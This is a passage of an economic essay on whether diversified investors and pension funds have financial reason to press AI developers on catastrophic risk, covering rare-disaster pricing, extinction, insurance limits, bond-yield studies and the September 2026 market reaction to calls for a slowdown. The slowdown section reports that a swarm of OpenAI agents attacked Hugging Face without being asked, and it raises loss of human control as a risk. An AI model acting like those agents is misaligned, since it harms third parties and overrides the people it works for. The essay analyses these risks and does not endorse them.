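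Shareholders can't impose limits on companies they don't own, and Tröger points out that state-owned and privately held companies escape their pressure. Only law can bind every company, at least within one country. ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, therefore includes support for new laws among the tools in its stewardship guide for trustees (ICCR 2025).

### AI catastrophe and Gordon's tests

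No published work appears to have applied Gordon's tests to AI catastrophe. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues come closest in *Financing Our Final Hour* (2024), which lists universal ownership among the reasons for institutional investors to reduce global catastrophic risks and mentions advanced AI as a possible future target for investor campaigns. They also searched a sample of 15,000 papers on catastrophic risk for work on corporate governance or business ethics, and found one relevant piece, which didn't directly address global catastrophes.

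The tests give roughly these results:

| Test | Climate change | Bank failure | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects the whole economy | Yes | Yes, if the bank is large | Yes, by definition |
| Could happen suddenly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Comes from companies in the portfolio | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Fund managers can judge it | Roughly | Roughly | Not yet |
| Shareholders can help reduce it | Disputed | Probably | Uncertain |

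AI catastrophe clearly passes the first two tests, the first by definition. It partly passes the third, because index funds own shares in most of the leading developers but not in OpenAI, and governments can build or fund their own models.

Judging the risk is the hardest part. Climate investors can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and use estimates of damage per degree of warming, and bank investors can look at how much capital a bank has to absorb losses, but there is no comparable unit for the danger from an AI model. If developers published the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and reported security breaches, investors could compare developers more easily. But a fund manager still couldn't convert this information into a probability of catastrophe with much confidence, and so couldn't calculate how much return to give up for a safer developer.

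The result on the fifth test depends largely on the waterbed problem. Pressure on one developer could prevent an accident at that company, but it would do less to prevent a danger that any competitor could create a few months later.

A single AI developer might cause a catastrophe by itself, and in this respect AI is more like banking than climate change. A hedge fund with a large stake in that developer would probably want it to grow faster, just as it would want a bank to take more risk. By Gordon's reasoning, diversified funds should therefore give AI developers direct attention instead of waiting for hedge funds to raise the issue.

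*AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) collects the voting policies, expectations and company engagements of investors that have started to act on AI risks. Railpen, which invests the pensions of British railway workers, describes the AI issues it works on as system-wide and says that improving its own approach won't be enough. Gordon's theory gives such investors a reason to press AI developers, but several developers have a controlling owner, which he warns leaves a company relatively insulated from that pressure.

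## How an AI catastrophe would reach an investment portfolio

Pension funds could survive some AI catastrophes, but others would leave no beneficiaries alive. Universal owner theory applies much better to disasters that people survive than to extinction.

### Disasters that investors survive

The price of a share depends on the profits investors expect and on the yearly return they require. A disaster can change both. The share in the earlier example pays $8 a year and costs $100 because investors require 8%. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack spreads through a software supplier that thousands of companies use, and wipes out a whole year's profit. If business then goes back to normal, the shareholder has lost about $8. But if investors fear another attack and start to require 9%, the price also falls to about $89, and the shareholder loses about another $11.

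An engineered pandemic would probably reduce profits for longer, because it would kill workers and customers and keep survivors away from shops and offices. If it cut profits by 20% permanently, share prices would fall by 20% even if investors required the same return as before. Share prices are a poor guide to how bad a pandemic is, though. In 2020 American shares fell by about a third in five weeks and were back at record highs by August, but Covid-19 kept killing people for years.

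A financial or political breakdown could do more harm to shareholders than either, because a share is only a legal claim. If a government seizes companies or courts stop enforcing contracts, shareholders can lose their whole investment even if the factories keep running.

Investors could also lose money on the AI companies themselves. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Seven large AI-related companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index by Caldecott's count, so a 30% fall in their shares would cost a world index fund about 6% even if the incident did little direct damage. An index fund usually owns both careful and careless developers, so it can press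 the careless ones in a way that someone who owns only a careful developer can't.

### What a small chance of disaster does to prices

In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz suggested that rare disasters explain why shares have returned so much more than government bills. Investors want a higher return for holding an asset that could collapse just when they are poorest. Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006 by counting the economic collapses of the twentieth century, including those during the world wars and the Great Depression. He estimated the chance of one at 1.5% to 2% a year.

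Suppose AI adds a 0.5% chance each year of a disaster that permanently cuts profits by 60%. The $100 share then loses value as follows:

1. The average loss is 0.3% a year, as in the earlier crash example. Investors who cared only about averages would discount the $8 at 8.3% instead of 8%, which gives a price of about $96.
2. Investors also care about when the loss comes. Suppose the disaster cuts what they can consume by 30%. An extra dollar is then worth more to them than it is today. With a risk aversion of 4, the figure Barro used, it is worth 1/0.7⁴, or about 4.2 times as much.
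3. They therefore price the share as if the disaster had a chance of 2.1% a year. The weighted loss is 2.1% × 60%, or about 1.25% a year, and the price is 8/0.0925, or about $86.

The threat of the disaster therefore lowers the share's price by about 14%. A fund that could remove the threat would raise the value of its shares by about 16%.

 

The calculation holds the safe interest rate at 3%, but fear of the disaster would probably lower it. In the simplest version of the model, the rate falls by about 1.6 percentage points, which raises the share price to about $104. Later versions make different assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, and in those versions share prices fall. A pension fund is worse off either way, because its shares will pay much less if the disaster comes.

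The 16% gain also requires traders to have noticed the danger. If they ignore it, the share still costs $100, and a successful safety campaign doesn't raise the price. The fund only avoids a later loss, and it could never prove to its members that the loss would have happened.

### The most a portfolio can lose

Human extinction would leave nobody to receive dividends. Companies might keep operating after a permanent loss of human control, but people's shares would be worth only what the AI systems in charge chose to honour. An investor would count either outcome as a 100% loss, the largest possible.

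Suppose again that an owner holds 1% of every listed company, that these companies are together worth $100 trillion, and that a safety measure costs an AI developer $20 billion. The owner gains financially if the measure lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 5,000. If we also count the lives of 8 billion people at $1 million each, less than a tenth of the value American regulators use, the loss from extinction rises by $8,000 trillion. The measure is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance by only about 1 in 400,000. Because the owner can lose no more than the value of the portfolio, the measure must reduce the risk about 80 times as much to be worth it to the owner.

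The cap can also lead an owner to rank dangers in the wrong order. If this owner had a $1 trillion portfolio, removing a 1% chance of a 60% crash would be worth an expected $6 billion to it, while removing a 0.5% chance of extinction would be worth $5 billion. If it could fund only one campaign, it would choose to prevent the crash.

Even so, 1 in 5,000 is not a high bar for people who take extinction seriously. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 10% chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. If that figure is right, the measure needs to remove only one five-hundredth of the risk. The financial argument can therefore still support substantial spending on safety, though much less than the lives at stake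 would justify. Quigley's version of the theory, in which funds protect the society their portfolios depend on, comes closer to counting the harm that a purely financial calculation omits.

Share prices would give a reckless developer almost no warning, because a developer that raised the risk of extinction for everyone wouldn't look worse than the rest of the market. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that people presumably place no value on payments that would arrive after human extinction. A higher chance of extinction therefore lowers the price of every future payment, whoever makes it. If the annual chance rises by 0.5 percentage points, the $100 share falls to about $94, and shares in a bakery fall as much as shares in an AI developer if their profits arrive at similar times. The blogger thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's securities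 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the stock and the bond do equally well if everyone dies.

### Why the developer does not bear the whole loss

Victims of a survivable disaster could sue the developer, but the threat of lawsuits does not remove the need for outside pressure, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. In the earlier example, a $20 billion safety measure cut by 0.5 percentage points the chance of an incident that would cost other listed companies $6 trillion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so the measure saves them at most an expected $5 billion. They would refuse to pay $20 billion for it even if courts were certain to hold the company responsible for all the damage.

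Victims would recover far less than $1 trillion, because most of an AI developer's value comes from profits it has yet to earn. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The November listing and the private sale of shares could have raised that to about $250 billion at most, which would cover 4% of a $6 trillion loss. The company had also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, so its suppliers would compete with the victims for the remaining money.

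Insurance could in principle fix this, because an insurer that had to pay for the damage would charge reckless developers more or refuse to cover them. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Anthropic added that it might fail to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

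Nearly a third of the 335-page filing consists of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. The passage is a warning, not an estimate of what insurers could pay. Still, insurers have acted as though they agree with it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money instead, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*.

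Their caution makes sense because insurance, like diversification, fails when losses happen together, and a flaw in a widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once.

The market for AI insurance may grow. National Law Review compares it to cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded the new risk from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because cyber policies usually exclude injuries and physical damage, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports. Specialists quoted there say insurers may impose their own standards for AI use before governments do, which could prevent some of the smaller disasters.

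A universal owner benefits less from insurance than the developer does, because it also owns shares in the insurers. If a listed insurer pays a listed utility for a ruined power grid, the money moves from one of the owner's holdings to another. The owner gains only if insurance makes the accident less likely, or if somebody outside its portfolio pays.

### Looking for AI risk in market prices

If markets already priced these dangers, a fund could estimate how much it would gain from reducing them. Economists have looked for signs of such pricing mainly in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

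Chow and colleagues start from a standard formula for the real rate, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ reflects how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. A chance of extinction also reduces the reason to save, so it raises ρ and therefore the rate. Using inflation-linked bonds, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, the three economists found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher.

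In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

There are several ways out of that choice. The 2023 paper concedes that rates could stay low if AI makes the future more uncertain, or if new products keep extra money as valuable to people once they are rich as it was before. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI enriched the owners of a few companies and put many other people out of work, people worried about losing their jobs would save more, and rates could fall.

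For stewardship, the bigger problem is that the method can't detect small risks. A 0.5% yearly chance of extinction raises the real rate by only about half a percentage point. The survivable disaster in the worked example lowers it by about 1.6 points, so rates could be lower when investors fear both than when they fear neither. Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but they are poor evidence of whether investors fear a catastrophe.

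Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in bond yields instead of their level. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The results also passed statistical tests designed for small samples.

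A fall in interest rates is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts for good news about AI. In the simplest model, it means either that an average AI release lowered investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or that it lowered the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster AI progress made investors think both extinction and abundance were less likely.

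Other economists have proposed more ordinary explanations for falling yields. AI gains may go to wealthy households that save a lot and want safe assets. Or investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer, an explanation that Andrews and Farboodi credit to Howard Kung and colleagues. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, likewise question whether falling yields mean that investors have become gloomier about growth. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Bond traders seem to react to AI news, but nobody has yet shown that they are reacting to catastrophic risk.

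Share prices are even harder to interpret, because they depend on expected profits as well as interest rates. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden leap in AI that raises total output by 50% but cuts the typical investor's consumption by 25%, because most of the gains go to owners of private AI companies. Listed AI shares do well then, so investors pay extra for them as insurance. If the yearly chance of the leap is 1% and extinction is impossible, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If a fifth of such leaps end in extinction, a link Chen takes from the economist Charles Jones, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

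AI agents wrote the body of Chen's paper, and he warns in his preface that one of its propositions, on whether households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The pricing result doesn't rest on that proposition. The result is awkward for universal owner theory because, in Chen's model, an event that makes most people poorer can raise the value of the shares they hold, and a fund that watched only its portfolio would miss the disaster. Investors also can't infer the danger from share prices, because the model gives AI shares a multiple 1.7 times that of other shares both when the yearly chance of a leap is 0.8% and extinction is impossible, and when the chance is 1% and a fifth of leaps kill everyone.

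## Whether diversified investors gain more from faster AI or from safer AI

In the examples so far, a safety measure costs one AI developer $20 billion and costs other companies nothing. That assumption is reasonable for a measure like better security at one company. But if every developer slowed down, the banks, drug makers and retailers in a diversified investor's portfolio would also wait longer for better AI.

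### The case for speed

AI has been very good for shareholders. The PHLX index of chip companies had gained 57% in 2026 by the close on 14 September, even after losses that day, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The S&P 500 gained 11.3% over the same period, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026). Smaller American companies in the Russell 2000 index gained 16.5%, so AI was not the only thing lifting shares.

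A universal owner would probably gain more from higher productivity at companies that use AI but don't build it than from growth at the AI giants. If AI raised profits by 10% at the four fifths of MSCI World outside the seven AI-related giants, the index would gain as much as if the giants' profits rose by 40%. Competition would force companies to pass some of the savings on to customers as lower prices, but many of those customers are also in the index.

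Shareholders could gain even if AI added nothing to total output, because income could move from wages to profits. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones lists both long-run growth and the split of income between labour and capital among the things AI might change. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 that companies earn, and owners receive $40. If AI lets companies cut their wage bills by 10%, the owners' income rises to $46, a gain of 15%.

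Most pension savers would lose from that shift. A worker might earn $60,000 a year in wages and $8,000 a year from $100,000 in shares. A 10% pay cut would cost her $6,000 a year, while a 15% rise in profits would bring her only $1,200. She would need $500,000 in shares to break even. A retired member with no wages to lose would gain, so members of the same fund can want opposite things. The fund could also take in less money later, because contributions fall when pay does.

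### A break-even rule for delay

The case for safety starts from the fact that a delay mostly postpones the gains from AI, while a disaster destroys them. Let d be the fraction of the portfolio's value that a delay costs, Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and L the fraction of the portfolio that the catastrophe would destroy. The delay pays if

Δp × L > d

With d at 3% and a 60% loss, delay is justified only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If that probability were 4% to begin with, even eliminating it wouldn't justify the delay.

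A one-year delay gives a d of roughly 3% if AI would otherwise raise all profits by two thirds, immediately and forever. With that increase, the $100 share from the earlier examples would pay $13.33 a year instead of $8 and be worth about $167. A year's delay would cost its owner the first year's extra $5.33, which is worth about $4.94 today, or 3% of $167. Even if nearly all the market's value came from AI, a one-year delay could cost at most about 7.4%, because investors who require an 8% return value a payment 7.4% less if it arrives a year later.

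| Inputs | Fall in probability needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, 60% loss | 5 |
| Two-year delay | 9.5 |
| One-year delay, but AI would raise profits by only 10% | 1.1 |
| Catastrophe destroys 20% of the portfolio | 15 |
| Catastrophe destroys all of it | 3 |
| Catastrophe would come in ten years, not now | 11 |
| Each dollar lost in the catastrophe counts 4.2 times | 1.2 |

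The last row uses the weight from the earlier pricing example and applies only to disasters that people survive.

An investor who expects larger gains from AI should be less willing to delay it, unless she also thinks that more powerful AI is more dangerous. Assuming a worse catastrophe soon stops strengthening the case for safety, because a portfolio can't lose more than 100% of its value.

The least certain input is how much a delay would lower the probability of catastrophe, which depends on what developers do with the time. The risk might fall a lot if they spend a year on better methods for controlling their models, but hardly at all if they just wait or if a developer in another country carries on. For an investor who accepts the 10% median from the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and counts that outcome as a total loss, a year's delay would have to remove about 30% of the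 risk to be worthwhile.

### Four scenarios for AI and society

The rule assumes that a delay ends. Jakob Thomä and Caldecott published four scenarios in March 2026 that help to show what happens if it doesn't. The scenarios are part of the Silicon Boundaries framework, which is built around a "safe operating space" for AI. If the use of AI exceeds what society can absorb, its contribution to instability outweighs its benefits. If use falls below the safe space, people miss out on benefits, and data centres built for more use lose their value.

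| Scenario | AI-related investments | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Goldilocks | Hold up | Stays within the boundaries |
| Luddite | Lose value through regulation, backlash or poor economics | Escapes the harm |
| Gilded Cage | Hold up | Suffers serious harm and a two-tier economy |
| Icarus | Lose value | Suffers serious harm |

An investor who supports a slowdown to avoid the Icarus scenario may end up in the Luddite scenario instead. If Luddite halved the value of the seven giants, a world index fund would lose about 10%. A slowdown that made Luddite 10 percentage points more likely would therefore cost the fund about 1% on average, on top of the cost of the delay itself.

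The break-even rule works worst in the Gilded Cage scenario, where the worker with $100,000 in shares could lose her job while her pension fund did well, as in Chen's model.

The framework gives no probabilities, so investors can't use it to decide whether AI should slow down. It does show that speed is only one thing investors can try to influence. Society can enlarge the safe space by training people and regulating AI well, and Caldecott wants investors to judge each company by whether it enlarges or shrinks that space.

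### Jones on growth and extinction

The break-even rule also counts every dollar equally. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and this assumption greatly changes how much risk is worth taking. Jones studied this question for society as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses when to stop. It should continue as long as

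δ × v(c) < g

Here g is the 10% growth, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. If δ is 2%, the expected annual loss is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never start. If δ is 1%, the loss is 6%, and society should start.

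It should also stop eventually, because v(c) rises as people get richer and have more to lose. How quickly it rises depends on the utility function, which describes how much people value consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. The risk aversion γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With today's consumption set at 1 and δ at 1%, society stops when v(c) reaches 10:

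- With γ at 1, v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is about one in three.
- With γ at 2, v(c) is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

The gap arises because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and would equal 7 with infinite wealth. A person whose utility can rise by at most a sixth has little reason to gamble with her life. When γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, so enough extra wealth can justify almost any gamble.

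In a second model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
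| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life changes the answer so much because it has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a person who wants to stay alive can weigh the extra years directly against the chance that AI kills her. If society also cares more about the distant future, the cutoffs with infinite consumption and a halved death rate rise above 90%, though without the longer lives, caring more about the future lowers the cutoffs.

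Jones admits that he made up his values for the yearly risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

A fund that wanted only to maximise its expected value would accept a higher risk of extinction than anyone in these tables. It would have no risk aversion, which in the first model makes v(c) equal to 1 at every level of wealth. In return for 10% growth, the fund would accept up to a 10% yearly chance of extinction, while the average American would accept up to 1.7%. People on low incomes would accept more than the average American, because extra money helps them more. With γ at 2, somebody with half the average consumption would accept up to 4%, and somebody with twice the average up to 0.8%.

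The second model can also put a value on delay, although Jones doesn't use it that way. With γ at 2, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.6 points if AI would halve the death rate. The break-even rule asked for 3 points when the portfolio loses everything. So members who cared about their own lives should be much keener on a delay than a fund that counts only their money. (A pension fund that promises income for life has an odd problem here. Longer lives are the best argument for speed in this model, and they would make the fund's promises more expensive.)

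The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which may be the best alternative to adopting it now. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, an online commentary on the paper, adds the option to pause. Its original table of results contained a coding error. After correction, a pause is optimal in some cases.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita.

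Jones's baseline case assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. It also assumes that people have a risk aversion of 2 and care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, they should spend 8.3% a year. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

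These numbers are enormous, and I wouldn't expect a government to act on them. But they suggest that the conclusion doesn't depend on caring about people in the distant future. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the same point about catastrophe policy in general.

A shareholder would pay far less than 15.8% of GDP, which in the United States alone is more than $4 trillion a year. If one investor owned every listed company in the world, together worth $100 trillion, lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67% would bring her a one-time gain of about $330 billion.

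### The market falls of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

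He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought companies were more likely to hold back new capabilities than to slow their research.

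AI shares fell around the world on the Monday. The closing figures below come from The Standard, Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| PHLX chip index | −5.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | −3.3% |
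| S&P 500 technology companies | −1.67% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| S&P 500 communication services companies | +2.79% |
| Adobe | +5.3% |
| Autodesk | +7.8% |

The S&P 500 fell after a few executives only talked about slowing AI. This is the most direct evidence that slowing AI costs diversified investors money. If the entire fall was the cost of an expected delay, the delay would have to cut the chance of a 60% loss by 0.8 percentage points to be worth it.

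But investors may not have expected much of a delay. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, noted that nobody had announced a halt to training and doubted that the slowdown was real. If investors saw only a 10% chance of a slowdown, one they were sure of would cost ten times as much, nearly 5%.

On the other hand, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. This counts against the claim that any slowdown would collapse the AI economy and take the American economy down with it, which the writer Charlie Warzel attributes to industry leaders in The Week's *Anthropic*. Other companies in the same portfolio stood to gain much of what chipmakers lost. Luria expected Microsoft, Amazon and Google to respond to slower progress by building fewer data centres and keeping the cash. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors similarly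 argued in Reporter.gr's *Wall Street* that lower investment would slow profits but probably raise free cash flow, and with it the price investors pay for each dollar of profit. Shares in software companies such as Adobe, which had been falling because investors thought AI would take their business, recovered. A universal owner does not benefit from AI profits that come at the expense of her other holdings.

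Investors had other news to react to that day. Oil closed above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which by itself was bad news for SoftBank.

Even if there had been no other news that day, the fall couldn't have shown whether investors feared delay or danger, because Amodei raised both in the same essay. An investor who read it learned that AI companies might slow down, that AI was advancing faster than she may have thought, and that one of the best-informed people in the industry was worried about a catastrophe. She might have sold Nvidia for the first reason or the last. The rise in software shares does point toward delay, since a disaster would presumably hurt software companies too. But a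 greater fear of extinction lowers all share prices together, and nobody could distinguish that from the effect of higher interest rates.

Some investors may also have expected a slowdown to help the leading developers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies are using safety to protect themselves from smaller competitors. If he is right, a slowdown could raise the developers' profits while their customers, most of which diversified investors also own, paid higher prices. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law.

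A delay that came without new warnings would be a better test. On 30 November, about Anthropic's eighth trading day, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The shares rose, and were up 11.4% when EconoTimes published *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026), before trading ended. But this test is flawed too. MSCI was adding the shares to its indices at that day's close, so index funds had to buy, and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

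### Safety measures that cost little time

Many safety measures don't require anyone to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three mainly require money and staff time. Only the last two are meant to slow development. Caldecott's questionnaire for investors asks separately about independent audits and about slowing progress, so an investor can favour audits and still want AI to advance quickly.

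The break-even reduction in risk differs greatly between the two groups. Suppose the leading developers together spent an extra $10 billion a year, forever, on audits, security and incident reporting. Discounted at 8%, that spending would have a present cost of $125 billion, or 0.125% of a $100 trillion market. It would break even if it cut the chance of a 60% loss by about 0.2 percentage points, whereas a one-year delay would have to cut that chance by 5 points.

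Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a year's delay costs investors 3%, a 14-day delay costs about 0.1% and a 90-day delay about 0.7%. To break even, the 14-day delay would need to cut the chance of a 60% loss by about 0.2 percentage points, and the 90-day delay by about 1.2 points. The delays would add up over several generations of models, but a developer could continue other work during them.

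A delay looks much more expensive to an investor who owns shares in only one developer than to an index fund, which also owns shares in the developer's rivals. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The two groups overlap somewhat. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to improve the security around its model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to Tech Trenches, the company also warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. An audit improves safety only if the developer acts on the findings, which may well mean holding a model back.

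A diversified investor should probably ask for audits and incident reports first. They are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if they help only a little. The case for delay depends on how much the risk would fall if developers took more time, and audits and incident reports would give her some evidence about that.

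## Whether fund managers and pension funds have reason to act

Safety audits may be well worth their cost to a teacher whose pension fund invests across the whole market, but she doesn't vote the fund's shares. An asset manager usually does, and its fee gives it only a tiny fraction of any gain to its clients.

### What a safer market earns a manager

Suppose a manager with $10 trillion in index funds charges 0.05% a year, and its campaign for safer AI raises share prices by 0.1%. Its clients gain $10 billion, and the manager collects 0.05% of that, or $5 million, in extra fees each year. Even if it kept those clients forever, the extra fees would be worth only about $62 million today at a discount rate of 8%, less than 1% of what the clients gained.

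A rival manager with the same funds does better, because it collects the same extra fees without paying for a campaign. The manager that paid can't advertise higher returns, since both firms track the same indices. Like Gordon, Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that a manager bears the whole cost of any stewardship but shares the benefit with everyone.

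The $20 billion safety measure from the earlier example brings listed companies as a group an expected net gain of $10 billion. A manager that held 10% of each of these companies would gain $1 billion for its clients and $500,000 a year for itself, enough to employ one or two specialists.

The manager could easily lose more than that. If the campaign drove away clients holding 0.1% of the $10 trillion, the manager would lose $5 million a year in fees, wiping out what it earned from the 0.1% rise in prices. Some clients might well leave, because American managers already face political and legal pressure over campaigns of this kind.

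Gordon's reply, that a crash cuts the manager's own income, is stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary risks. This manager earns $5 billion a year in fees, worth about $62 billion at an 8% discount rate. Removing a one-time 0.5% chance of a permanent 60% fall in share prices would be worth about $190 million to the manager and $30 billion to its clients. But no campaign is sure to work, and one with a one in twenty chance of removing that risk would be worth about $9 million to the manager. Each large manager could still wait for another to pay for the campaign.

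### Too many companies to know well

In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*, Goshen and Hamdani (2023) doubt that the big managers would do this work well even if they wanted to. BlackRock voted on 165,738 items at 17,055 shareholder meetings in 2021, and its funds charged 0.25% on average. Vanguard's funds voted on 137,826 items in the first half of that year and charged 0.08%. Fees this low don't pay for close study of each company, so managers prefer rules they can apply to all companies.

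Applying one rule to every company sometimes works. Many companies used to have staggered boards, in which only a third of the directors faced election each year. Research suggested that companies were worth more on average without staggered boards, and institutional investors got rid of most of them. Goshen and Hamdani think a uniform emissions target, such as a 10% cut every year, would work much less well. An airline, for example, can't buy electric planes, so it would have to cancel flights, and some of the passengers would drive instead.

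This objection is weaker for AI because only a handful of listed companies train frontier models. Ten specialists could follow all of them closely, which would cost a manager $5 million a year at $500,000 each. A demand for independent audits or incident reports also applies reasonably well to every developer. Judging whether a particular model is safe to release is much harder and requires confidential information that shareholders don't normally get.

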